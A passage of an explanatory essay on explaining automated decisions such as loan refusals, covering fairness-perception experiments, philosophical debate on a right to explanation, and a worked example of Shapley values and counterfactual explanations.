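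Neither appeal made participants feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new human decision. Most of the improvement in procedural fairness came from ratings of whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer.

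Procedural fairness ratings predicted overall fairness ratings more strongly than informational fairness ratings did, with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27. This is some evidence that people care more about a fair process than about good information. It doesn't show that an appeal raises overall fairness ratings more than an explanation does, because the coefficients reflect correlations between ratings, and an appeal affects only some parts of procedural fairness.

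### What the human does

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human a larger role. They used a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI assessed a reported property and a warning letter went out automatically. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter.

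The 223 participants rated the civil servant with an AI as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also rated the pair higher on integrity. People who gave high ratings for ability and integrity tended to rate the whole process as fairer, and human involvement seemed to affect perceived fairness through these two ratings. Benevolence did not clearly predict fairness after controlling for the other two. People might care more about whether a decider is competent and principled than whether it is kind, but those who already like the process may also rate the decider higher on every quality.

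The experiment compared an AI alone with a human using an AI. It didn't compare different humans, such as an expert and a junior clerk, so it can't show which of them people would want.

Before the experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers and could receive such a warning. One wanted "a real person who is available to explain, who is polite", but neither version of the experiment included a human explainer. Twenty of the 21 judged the decider's integrity by how the system reached its conclusion, and asked for a clear statement of the rule they had broken. In the experiment, however, integrity ratings did not differ overall between a system that applied rules and one that calculated a probability.

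Other results suggest that the human's role matters. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four degrees of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees to places. Henning and Langenbach cite this work as evidence that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagtegaal in which public employees saw some decisions as fairer when a human weighed the system's output. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who had a human supervise every algorithmic decision and found no significant difference.

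People may value a human who decides with a machine's advice more than a human who supervises a machine that decides. The wording in these experiments differs in too many other ways to be confident of this.

### The same reasons from a different messenger

No published experiment seems to vary only who delivers an explanation, with the decider and the reasons held constant. In such an experiment, an employee would explain an automated refusal to half the participants, and the other half would get the same reasons for the same refusal in an automated letter. Without one, nobody can say how much a human explainer adds to a good explanation.

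Schoeffer and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of who explains a decision, since both groups got the same reasons. But the company representative explained a human's decision and the automated system explained its own, so the groups differed in both who explained the decision and who made it. The German letters have the same limitation, because Meyer both made the decision and signed the explanation.

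Experiments outside decision-making have separated the effect of the source from that of the content by putting different labels on a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people read comments labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a combination of the two. Trust averaged 3.69 for comments labelled human and 2.93 for those labelled AI. The label had a much smaller effect in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), where trust averaged 3.80 for texts labelled human and 3.67 for texts labelled AI. The content mattered more than the label in that study. Texts written by language models averaged 3.85 and human-written texts 3.62, regardless of label. People trusted a language model's text most when it was labelled human.

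These results suggest that people would respond somewhat more warmly to a human messenger, and that a well-written explanation could matter more than who gives it. But people reading health information have not just been refused something. A refused applicant might be more grateful for a human voice, or more irritated by an employee who can only read out the computer's decision. She could also ask questions during a phone call, which she can't do with a labelled text.

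### When a fairness rating can mislead

Most participants in these experiments had lost nothing. Yurrita and colleagues wrote about Kim instead of asking people to imagine their own refusal, because people tend to call a process fair when it favours them. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 people on how AI allocates resources, a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness better than any other single factor, including the system's transparency. Writing about a stranger reduces this effect, but it also removes the disappointment that gives people who are really affected a motive to check the reasons.

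Evidence from real customers is scarce and less encouraging than evidence from imagined cases. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, including ones in finance, health, employment and public services. A non-technical explanation of how a system worked made people modestly more willing to let the system decide, mainly by improving their attitudes towards it and less by changing their beliefs about it. The explanation did not remove their privacy worries.

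*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested explanations on actual clients of a French robo-advisor, a service that recommends investments automatically. Some clients saw charts showing what their recommended level of risk was based on, and others saw the usual screen. The charts did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation or to use the platform more. Unlike people refused a loan, these clients could choose another option, in this case a different portfolio. Still, the result suggests that gains found in surveys may not appear when people's own money is at stake.

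The German experiment raises a different doubt, because even the empty reason increased ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. That reason was only that the authority had followed the regulations, which every public body has to do anyway. In the university case, when a human had signed the letter, participants rated the empty reason about as highly as the exact one, which was that the graduate had 8 credit points in physiological and biological psychology and needed 10. She could act only on the exact reason, for example by taking another course.

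Even the causal reasons sometimes explained little. The mother learned that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, but not why other children had got the places. Participants in the daycare case rated this reason highest, although the letter would have been the same if the authority had wrongly put her daughter at the bottom of the list. The Austrian applicants learned about the successful candidates' experience, which had no bearing on the overly personal interview questions. The explanation still raised the chatbot's rating for the fairness of the process by 0.40 points.

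Reassurance doesn't always work, however. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people completed an online job application exercise and then learned whether they had got the role. The researchers, Piercy and Baumler, concluded that employers should not try to convince applicants that their AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent the attempt. People may be less likely to question a modest reference to the rules than a claim to be fair, or people who have just applied for something may read more critically than people rating a stranger's letter.

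People do respond to the content of an explanation when it shows them something wrong. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated a system 2.50 points less fair when its explanation revealed discrimination than when it gave an ordinary explanation, though they rated the two systems as almost equally explainable. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, also describes a case in which explanations lowered perceived fairness by helping people see that a distribution was uneven. A good explanation of a bad decision should lower the decision's fairness rating, so a deployer that chooses explanations by how fair they make its decisions seem has an incentive to leave out the most useful part, which is the information that shows a decision was bad.

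*Explaining Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested four kinds of explanation on more than 160 people and found that some may be better at exposing a problem with the whole model, and others at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case. The loan explanation that Schoeffer and colleagues used listed gender and marital status among the factors. Yurrita and colleagues left both out of their version because they are legally protected characteristics. Participants in the Schoeffer study still rated informational fairness at 3.57 out of 5 on average. Telling people about a questionable criterion is informative, so a high informational rating is little evidence that the decision was lawful.

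Higher ratings can also do harm. Chao and Choi report that people who think an AI's decision is fair are far less inclined to question or appeal it. They warn employers not to use this to push people into accepting unfair outcomes. In the invented case, a letter that referred only to "our lending rules" might make the refusal seem fairer to the applicant, who would then be less likely to discover that the phone company had recorded the missed payment by mistake.

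## Arguments over whether a human's account is enough

The experiments show how people react to a refusal, but not what a bank owes the person it refuses. That is a moral question, and the argument for a human explainer goes roughly like this:

1. An organisation with power over people owes them reasons for what it does to them.
2. Those reasons must come from someone who can answer for them.
3. A machine can't answer for them.
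4. So a human must give the reasons.

Philosophers mostly defend or attack one step at a time, and some who accept the first don't go as far as the fourth.

### Whether the bank owes her reasons

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the first step on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan with the rules in mind and get mistakes corrected. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. They couldn't adapt to a standard they didn't know, or show that the model had rated them incorrectly.

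Vredenburgh thinks an interest like this supports a right only if it is weighty and under threat, nothing else would protect it as well, and the protection isn't too burdensome. Evidence that something went wrong is one less burdensome alternative to an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know how to interpret a "red", so Vredenburgh thinks they also need to hear why the employer considers the test relevant.

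Vredenburgh wants a fairly general explanation that states the rules behind the decision, why they are appropriate, and what people usually have to do to satisfy them. Vredenburgh also wants people who can't use this information alone to have free access to experts, such as the caseworkers who could once tell welfare claimants in Indiana which signature was missing. But the expert could be an AI system when an organisation is handing out benefits and no single decision matters too much. So this defence of the first step doesn't require a human explainer in every case.

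Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on democracy instead. People who authorise others to govern them must be able to find out whether those others are using their power properly. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community. They must be able to explain their decisions when asked, but they don't have to explain every one. A bank might satisfy much of this by opening its model to a regulator, without telling the applicant anything. Lazar is also writing about power that governs people, and an ordinary bank may not have that kind of power.

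In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. Depending on what is meant by "explanation", they say, it is superfluous, impossible to get, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right. The wrongly recorded missed payment could be one of these cases. How rare they are is partly a factual question, and a wrong entry in a credit file doesn't seem very unusual.

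Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026). An explanation that helps people stand up for themselves must be true and checkable. But some deciders discover their criteria along the way, as when a hiring panel realises what the job needs only after meeting a candidate. They argue that demanding full, checkable explanations in such cases would make the decisions worse, so self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They think legality, fairness and trust can still justify an explanation in particular cases. The objection hardly affects the invented bank, which fixed its criteria in advance, but it could affect a lender whose model derives its criteria from patterns in the data.

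In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people have in mind, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. Outcomes are good evidence about a whole system. By comparing thousands of decisions, a regulator could discover that a lender refuses too many women, but it probably wouldn't discover one phone company's mistake.

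### Who can answer for the reasons

Answering for a reason means taking questions about it, standing by it and facing consequences if it is false. Someone who only passes on a model's result can do little of this. Baum, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who decides with a machine's help is morally responsible for the decision only if they have access to an explanation of the machine's recommendation. A case worker who sees only the score of 49 would struggle to answer for it.

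In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. If so, the second step is open to question, because it is not obvious why the explanation must come from a human. An organisation can also answer for reasons it sends in an automated letter. When the Hamburg authority fined a company over unexplained credit card refusals, a good letter might have been enough to avoid the fine.

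The third step looks stronger. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) distinguishes causal explanations from explanations that give a decision-maker's reasons. Giving reasons involves answering questions about why the decision-maker thought something was right, and it assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Opaque models don't meet these conditions, and neither do the methods engineers use to explain them. The article recommends treating the output of these methods as causal explanations, because calling it reasons could lead people to expect too much and rely on it too heavily.

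A chatbot can take follow-up questions, so a machine may do part of the job. But it has no position to lose if its answers are false, and the bank has to take responsibility for them. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than its fourth step. Some person or organisation must be answerable for the reasons, and the applicant must be able to reach that person or organisation if she disputes the refusal, but a human needn't be the one who tells her the reasons.

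### Reasons that played no part

Even if a human explains the refusal to her, the reasons given may not be the ones that led to it. A case worker can offer a good justification that played no part in how the model or the bank reached its result.

In the first version, the case worker reads the whole application, thinks about the applicant's short time in her job and her missed payment, glances at the score and refuses the loan. The case worker's reasons are a good explanation if they would have led to a refusal regardless of the score. One way to test this is to ask whether the case worker would still have refused if the score had been 60. If so, the score made no difference. If the case worker was undecided until the score of 49 appeared, the account leaves out something that mattered, even though everything in it is true.

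In the second version, the case worker sees the 49, lets the refusal stand and only then looks through the applicant's file for a reason to give her. The applicant has almost no savings, so the case worker writes that borrowers without savings are more likely to default. This may be a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but the points table doesn't include savings. If the applicant saves €3,000 and applies again with everything else unchanged, she will get 49 again. The explanation also leaves out the missed payment.

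Lazar calls an account like the savings letter a "mere justification" and argues that it isn't enough when someone exercises power, because people also need to know which procedure the decider followed and who authorised it. An explanation may matter most when the decision was unjustified, in which case no true justification exists. Yet Lazar also thinks a person often has no valid complaint about a decision that was right on its merits, and that the wider public has the clearer complaint about how it was made. This is less convincing for the applicant, who can't tell whether the decision was right on its merits until she knows what it depended on.

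The savings letter also fails by Vredenburgh's more relaxed standard, which requires a true account of the rules but not usually the decider's own motives. Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering welfare payments, shows how useful such an account can be. It spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, so seasonal workers seemed to have been earning while they claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct false debts without learning anything more about their own cases. A caseworker who justified each debt by saying that people must repay overpayments would have hidden the error, even though the principle is sound.

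Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, complain that work on explainable AI has neglected justification. Software may highlight the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk result without explaining why those parts suggest cancer, so a doctor who disagrees with the result still has little reason to accept it.

The applicant can't easily tell which case worker she has, because both could send the same letter. A bank could make the difference visible by having case workers record their reasons before they see the score. Finding out how often reviewers really decide afresh requires evidence rather than philosophical argument.

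### The double-standard objection

Humans, too, may routinely give reasons that didn't cause their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards.

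In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. They weren't lying, and a case worker who blames a refusal on the applicant's job history could be equally sincere and mistaken. The applicant's surname or the previous file may have influenced the decision.

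People don't seem to worry much about whether a human's account is enough. Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand explanations of algorithms, but not of judges, recruiters and doctors, because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises, either of which critics can reject. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

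Lazar's reply counts against the first premise. An institution can explain a human decision without examining anyone's private motives. It can show the procedure people followed, the evidence they used, the rationale they gave, and whether they treated like cases alike and had the authority to decide. An organisation that uses an algorithm could in principle show the same things, which is a reason to demand such explanations for both human and algorithmic decisions.

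The second premise is weaker, because a human and an AI can be equally opaque and both be too opaque. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque decisions threaten people's control over their lives whether a human or an AI makes them. But Vaassen doesn't require a complete explanation. When a hiring committee says that a candidate lacks relevant experience, people don't also expect an account of the members' brain activity. Vredenburgh similarly applies the right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and points out that US discrimination law already relies on statistical patterns rather than employers' accounts of their motives. If the hiring rate for one group is below about four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, for example, the employer must justify the practice.

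Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms than for humans. One possible reason is that a flaw in the bank's model affects everyone who applies, while a biased case worker affects only the people whose files they handle.

Another reply is that people can question humans, hold them to their reasons and punish them. If the applicant asks whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment, and the case worker says yes, the bank has more or less committed itself. If she then gets the missed payment removed from her record and the bank refuses her again, she has a specific complaint. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that other people can assess a human's explanation, even an imperfect one, when deciding whether to agree. Buijsman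 also suspects that people wouldn't make the effort to give reasons in important decisions if doing so didn't improve those decisions.

This reply is persuasive about what happens after the decision. Being held to a reason makes a case worker more careful and gives the applicant something to rely on. The reply does less to show that the reason was true, because punishment deters lying and the shoppers weren't lying. A model can have the advantage here, because the bank can rerun it without the missed payment to see whether the decision changes, while a case worker can't forget the payment and decide again. The reply also depends on someone questioning the case worker and on the bank honouring the answer. Otherwise, a human's reasons commit the bank to very little.

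### The charge that explanations cost lives

One argument against insisting on explanations in medicine is that it could kill people. Hatherley and colleagues report that the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits offset this risk, London argued, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". On this view, patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows why. Doctors already use treatments that they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

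Hatherley and colleagues answer that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, especially if they are experts themselves or have seen it make mistakes. Even if doctors' preference for systems they can understand is only a prejudice, designers may have to respect it for patients to benefit.

The preference for explainable systems may also be reasonable. Some pathologists in an earlier study wanted software only to flag suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, a system whose reasons they could follow might be more useful than a more accurate but opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues therefore suggest that always preferring accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice.

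The two sides are closer than their accusations suggest. London objects to a blanket preference for simple models. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems may bring large benefits, but object to preferring the more accurate model in every case. They disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. London puts it on anyone who would give up accuracy, whereas Hatherley and colleagues think that accuracy in testing doesn't yet show that patients will do better. Trials comparing patients' health under each kind of system could settle many particular disputes.

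Even if Hatherley and colleagues are right, their argument mostly favours models that doctors can read. They share Rudin's doubts about explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. Accuracy and readability also may not always conflict. Hatherley and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones, and Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that the conflict can disappear once developers specify exactly where and why they will use a model. Then either one model is both accurate and readable, or one option is clearly better for the purpose.

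The medical argument may prove little about loans. Lazar thinks people can tolerate opacity in medicine because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want much the same thing. These conditions often don't hold elsewhere. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and its interests differ from the applicant's. This fits the citizens' juries, which favoured accuracy in healthcare but not in the other scenarios.

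### Giving the AI a different job

Buijsman accepts much of the case for explanations but doesn't conclude that organisations must give up opaque AI. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, since people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and organisations need to know the reasons for a decision to find and correct mistakes. People also have a claim to a say in decisions about them, even when this doesn't change the result. In Buijsman's view, the decision must be explainable, but an opaque system can support it as long as the system doesn't largely replace the person deciding and leave them to check its output.

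Three examples show what this could look like:

- **Sepsis:** Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a system suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
- **Breast screening:** In a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI examined each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.
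- **Insurance claims:** A system pays claims that score above a threshold automatically. Claims below it go to an employee, who assesses them without AI help and approves a sizeable share. Anyone whose claim fails can talk to the person who rejected it.

The insurance example deals with the gap between reasons and causes better than most arrangements. The employee has no recommendation to follow, so a rejection has to rest on their own assessment. But the system still determines which claims employees review. If it sends them claims from one neighbourhood more often than identical claims from another, more people there will have their claims rejected, and each will get an honest explanation that leaves out the uneven referrals. Employees may also take the fact that the system didn't pay a claim as a sign that the claim looked suspicious. In breast screening, a woman whose scan only the AI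 flagged may not get a reason for her recall, though a doctor can explain the eventual diagnosis.

Buijsman doesn't treat the requirement as absolute. If an opaque system leads to better results even after all the problems with human oversight, outcomes are no reason to replace it with a readable but less accurate one. The objections about fairness and people's control over their lives would remain, and Buijsman takes them as a strong reason to look for another way of using the system. Some decisions will be harder to divide up than an insurance claim, and careful human assessment costs money, while organisations often buy AI to save money.

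The invented bank could adopt the insurance arrangement fairly easily. It would lend automatically to everyone with 55 points or more and send the other applications to a case worker who couldn't see the score. The case worker might still refuse the applicant because of the missed payment, but would have their own decision to explain and could tell her to check with the phone company.

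## How an explanation of one decision is computed

A bank employee who assesses an application without AI can explain the decision from memory. If the bank relies on a model's score, someone has to work out why the model produced it. Software for this mostly uses feature attribution or searches for a counterfactual.

Suppose the invented bank replaces its points table with a model trained on past loans. An applicant still needs 55 points. The model here uses only two inputs, yearly income and missed payments, to keep the arithmetic short. A man who earns €20,000 and has three missed payments applies and scores 40. Nobody can work through the model by hand, but the bank can run it on made-up applicants who mix his details with those of a typical applicant.

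| Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (typical) | None (typical) | 70 | Loan |
| €20,000 (his) | None (typical) | 60 | Loan |
| €40,000 (typical) | Three (his) | 65 | Loan |
| €20,000 (his) | Three (his) | 40 | Refusal |

His income alone lowers his score by 10 points, and his missed payments alone lower it by 5. Together they lower it by 30, because in this model missed payments reduce the score much more when income is low. The extra 15 points come from the combination, so any method that gives each input a share of the total needs a rule for splitting them.

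### Dividing the points between the inputs

The best-known rule comes from game theory, where it divides joint winnings among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP. The method starts with the typical applicant, swaps in the man's details one at a time and records how far the score moves at each step. These movements depend on the order of the swaps, so the method repeats the process for every order and averages the movements for each detail. This average is called the detail's *Shapley value*.

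| Order | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 to 60: −10 | 60 to 40: −20 |
| Missed payments first | 65 to 40: −25 | 70 to 65: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

In symbols, the share of input j is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs that leaves out j. The score when the inputs in S have the man's values and the rest have the typical ones is v(S). The second bracket is therefore the change from adding j, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of one half:

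- **Income:** ½ × (60 − 70) + ½ × (40 − 65) = −17.5
- **Missed payments:** ½ × (65 − 70) + ½ × (40 − 60) = −12.5

The shares add up to −30, the change from 70 to 40. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing a score meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, and an absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall.

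The shares are easy to misread, however. With a clean payment record, the man's score would have risen by 20 points, to 60, and he would have got the loan. But if he added the 12.5-point share for missed payments to his 40 points, he might conclude that he would have scored only 52.5 and still been refused. The share is less than 20 because it averages in the order where missed payments hardly matter, since the made-up applicant still has a typical income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that people routinely use explanations this way, to guess how a model would respond to a change.

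### A different comparison reverses the ranking

The theorem about the three conditions doesn't define an "absent" input, so someone has to choose what to compare the person with. In the example, an absent input takes the value of one reference person, which *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) calls Baseline Shapley. A common alternative averages the score over many people's values.

Suppose the bank compares the man with someone who has the same low income but no missed payments, and therefore scores 60. Swapping in his income now changes nothing, whichever detail goes first, so income gets a share of 0. Swapping in his missed payments always lowers the score from 60 to 40, so their share is −20.

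Income is the main reason for the refusal when his score is compared with a typical applicant's, but it isn't a reason at all when the comparison is with someone who has the same pay and a clean record. Both calculations are correct and use the same model.

A bank could hide how it treats people on low incomes by comparing them only with each other. Its refusal letters would then no longer list income as a reason, even though nobody had falsified a number. A bank that tells applicants each factor's share in the decision should therefore also tell them whom it compared them with.

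### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

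The man in the example has at least two such explanations. He would have scored 65 with a typical income and his own missed payments, and 60 with his own income and a clean record. Either change alone would have been enough for approval, which nobody could tell from the shares of −17.5 and −12.5.

A real model has more inputs, so software has to search for an approved case as close as possible to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and look for the made-up applicant x′ that minimises:

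λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the made-up one, f(x′) is the model's score for the made-up applicant, and y′ is the target score. The first term is large if the made-up applicant's score is far from the target, and the second is large if the two applicants differ a lot. The software increases λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, until the score is close enough to the target.

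The distance d has to measure euros and missed payments on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and adding up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by €10,000, raising the man's income by €20,000 adds 2 to the distance. This kind of distance tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation shorter.

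Missed payments cause a problem here. If more than half of applicants have none, the median absolute deviation is zero and the bank can't divide by it, so it has to choose another scale. If it counts each missed payment as 0.5, clearing all three costs 1.5, and a clean record is closer than a typical income. If it counts each as 1, clearing them costs 3, and the typical income is closer. (A smaller rise in income might also be enough, but the four scores don't show how small.)

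So even the "nearest" approval depends on a choice the applicant never sees. Many other approved cases usually lie a little further away, and some differ from the applicant's case in several inputs. The search can also stop at a case that is nearer than similar cases but not the nearest overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. They suggest giving people a varied set of the results, because one may depend on something the person can't change and another on something they can.

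Some of the advice is impossible to follow, because the search doesn't account for what people can change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to a student's data that would produce an average prediction. The data recorded race only as 0 for white or 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the advice for the black students in their examples included changing their race to white.

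None of them could act on that, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on their race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result. Likewise, a letter telling the man that he would have got the loan on €40,000 doesn't show that his missed payments didn't count against him.

A counterfactual also holds everything else constant, although in practice one change usually brings others. For example, someone who gets a higher income by changing jobs would lose points under the bank's old table for having just started the new job. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, so that the made-up applicant could exist.

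### The same explanation for a mistaken refusal

Now suppose that the three missed payments belong to another man with the same name. The bank gives the model the same inputs, so the four scores and the shares of −17.5 and −12.5 stay the same. The calculation does not use what the applicant actually paid or whether he would repay the loan. It describes how the inputs led to the score, and it would be identical whether the refusal was right or wrong.

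The list of shares might still help him, because he would see three missed payments that he doesn't recognise. But a counterfactual letter might mention only the higher income, which would give him no reason to check his payment record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

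An input can also get a share without being a sign of default. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reviews results in which popular methods systematically gave importance to inputs that were statistically independent of what the model was predicting. This can happen when a model uses one input to cancel out noise in another. A borrower who saw such an input on the list would probably assume the bank considers it a sign of risk.

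Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that if an explanation conflicts with a person's correct intuition about how the model should behave, the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case. The conflict does not prove that the person's own decision was wrong.

Their theorem about counterfactuals concerns two people who deserve the same decision and have very similar details, less than some chosen distance apart. If the model refuses one and approves the other, it must decide wrongly for someone within that distance of the refused person, possibly the person it approved.

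Freiesleben and colleagues imagine applicants described by one number between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve everyone from 0.5 upwards, but its flawed model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2 but approves someone just above 0.25. The refused applicant would be right to say that the two deserve the same treatment, but the model's mistake was approving the other person, since both should have been refused.

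They prove similar results for two other methods:

- **LIME** makes up cases around the applicant, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the scores. Suppose the formula fits well enough but has an input pushing in the wrong direction, for example a higher income lowering the chance of approval where it should raise it. Then the model's estimated probability is wrong for some nearby case, although every nearby decision may still be right.
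- **Anchors** finds a rule, such as "a long loan and little money in the account", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. If this rule conflicts with a valid reason for the opposite decision, and enough nearby cases fall under both, the model decides wrongly for someone nearby.

The theorems don't cover Shapley values. In a footnote, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that one version of Shapley values can't reliably detect even nearby errors, because it depends heavily on the model's output for cases far from the person's own. The theorems also don't show that explanations are useless for challenging a decision. The researchers accept that a nearby error can be a reason to start a challenge, but it is a weak reason because most models make errors somewhere.

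In an example using a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, a model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money would help, but the example doesn't show whether the applicant should have got the smaller loan or been refused both.

They recommend three other kinds of evidence, the first of which is correct data. If the man proves that his record is clean and the model then gives him 60, a bank that stands by its model has no good reason to keep refusing him. They would let people see the data used about them and try a limited number of other inputs. The EU's highest court has also suggested telling people how different personal data would have changed the result.

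The second is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in such choices, and 30 of them would approve the man. If he deserves the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about him, and if he doesn't, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That seems a good reason for a person to look at his case.

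The third is evidence the model never considered, such as a contract for a better job. The bank may be unable to estimate reliably how much such evidence changes his chance of repaying, so he would probably have to argue his case to someone. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this could be costly for lenders, but question whether an organisation that can't handle a challenge to a decision should automate it.

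### What one explanation reveals about other cases

Günther and colleagues prove a different limit. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the score alone would not rule out. Their main results for Shapley values concern decision trees, which compute an output by checking a series of conditions, such as whether income is above €25,000.

If a tree can contain any number of questions, Shapley values are never informative in this sense. For any shares the man gets and any other applicants he wonders about, there is a tree that gives him the same score and shares but treats those applicants completely differently. Getting explanations for more applicants doesn't solve this. The shares do become informative if he knows that the tree has no more than, say, three questions in a row.

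If the software guarantees that a counterfactual is the approved case nearest to the man's own, he learns that the model refuses everyone more similar to him than that case. Practical searches don't guarantee this, so he learns only that the model would approve one particular made-up applicant.

That may be the one case he cares about. If the bank tells him he would have got the loan with a clean record and everything else unchanged, he has a precise and useful answer. But a complicated model can reverse its decision after a tiny further change, and his income will probably have changed by the time he applies again.

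The proofs also concern what someone can conclude with certainty, and they assume inputs that can take any value within a range, unlike a count of missed payments. They don't show whether explanations are fairly reliable most of the time. Günther and colleagues think explanations can be useful for exploring data or fixing software, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, but they worry more about legal and safety-critical uses.

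### Disagreement and manipulation

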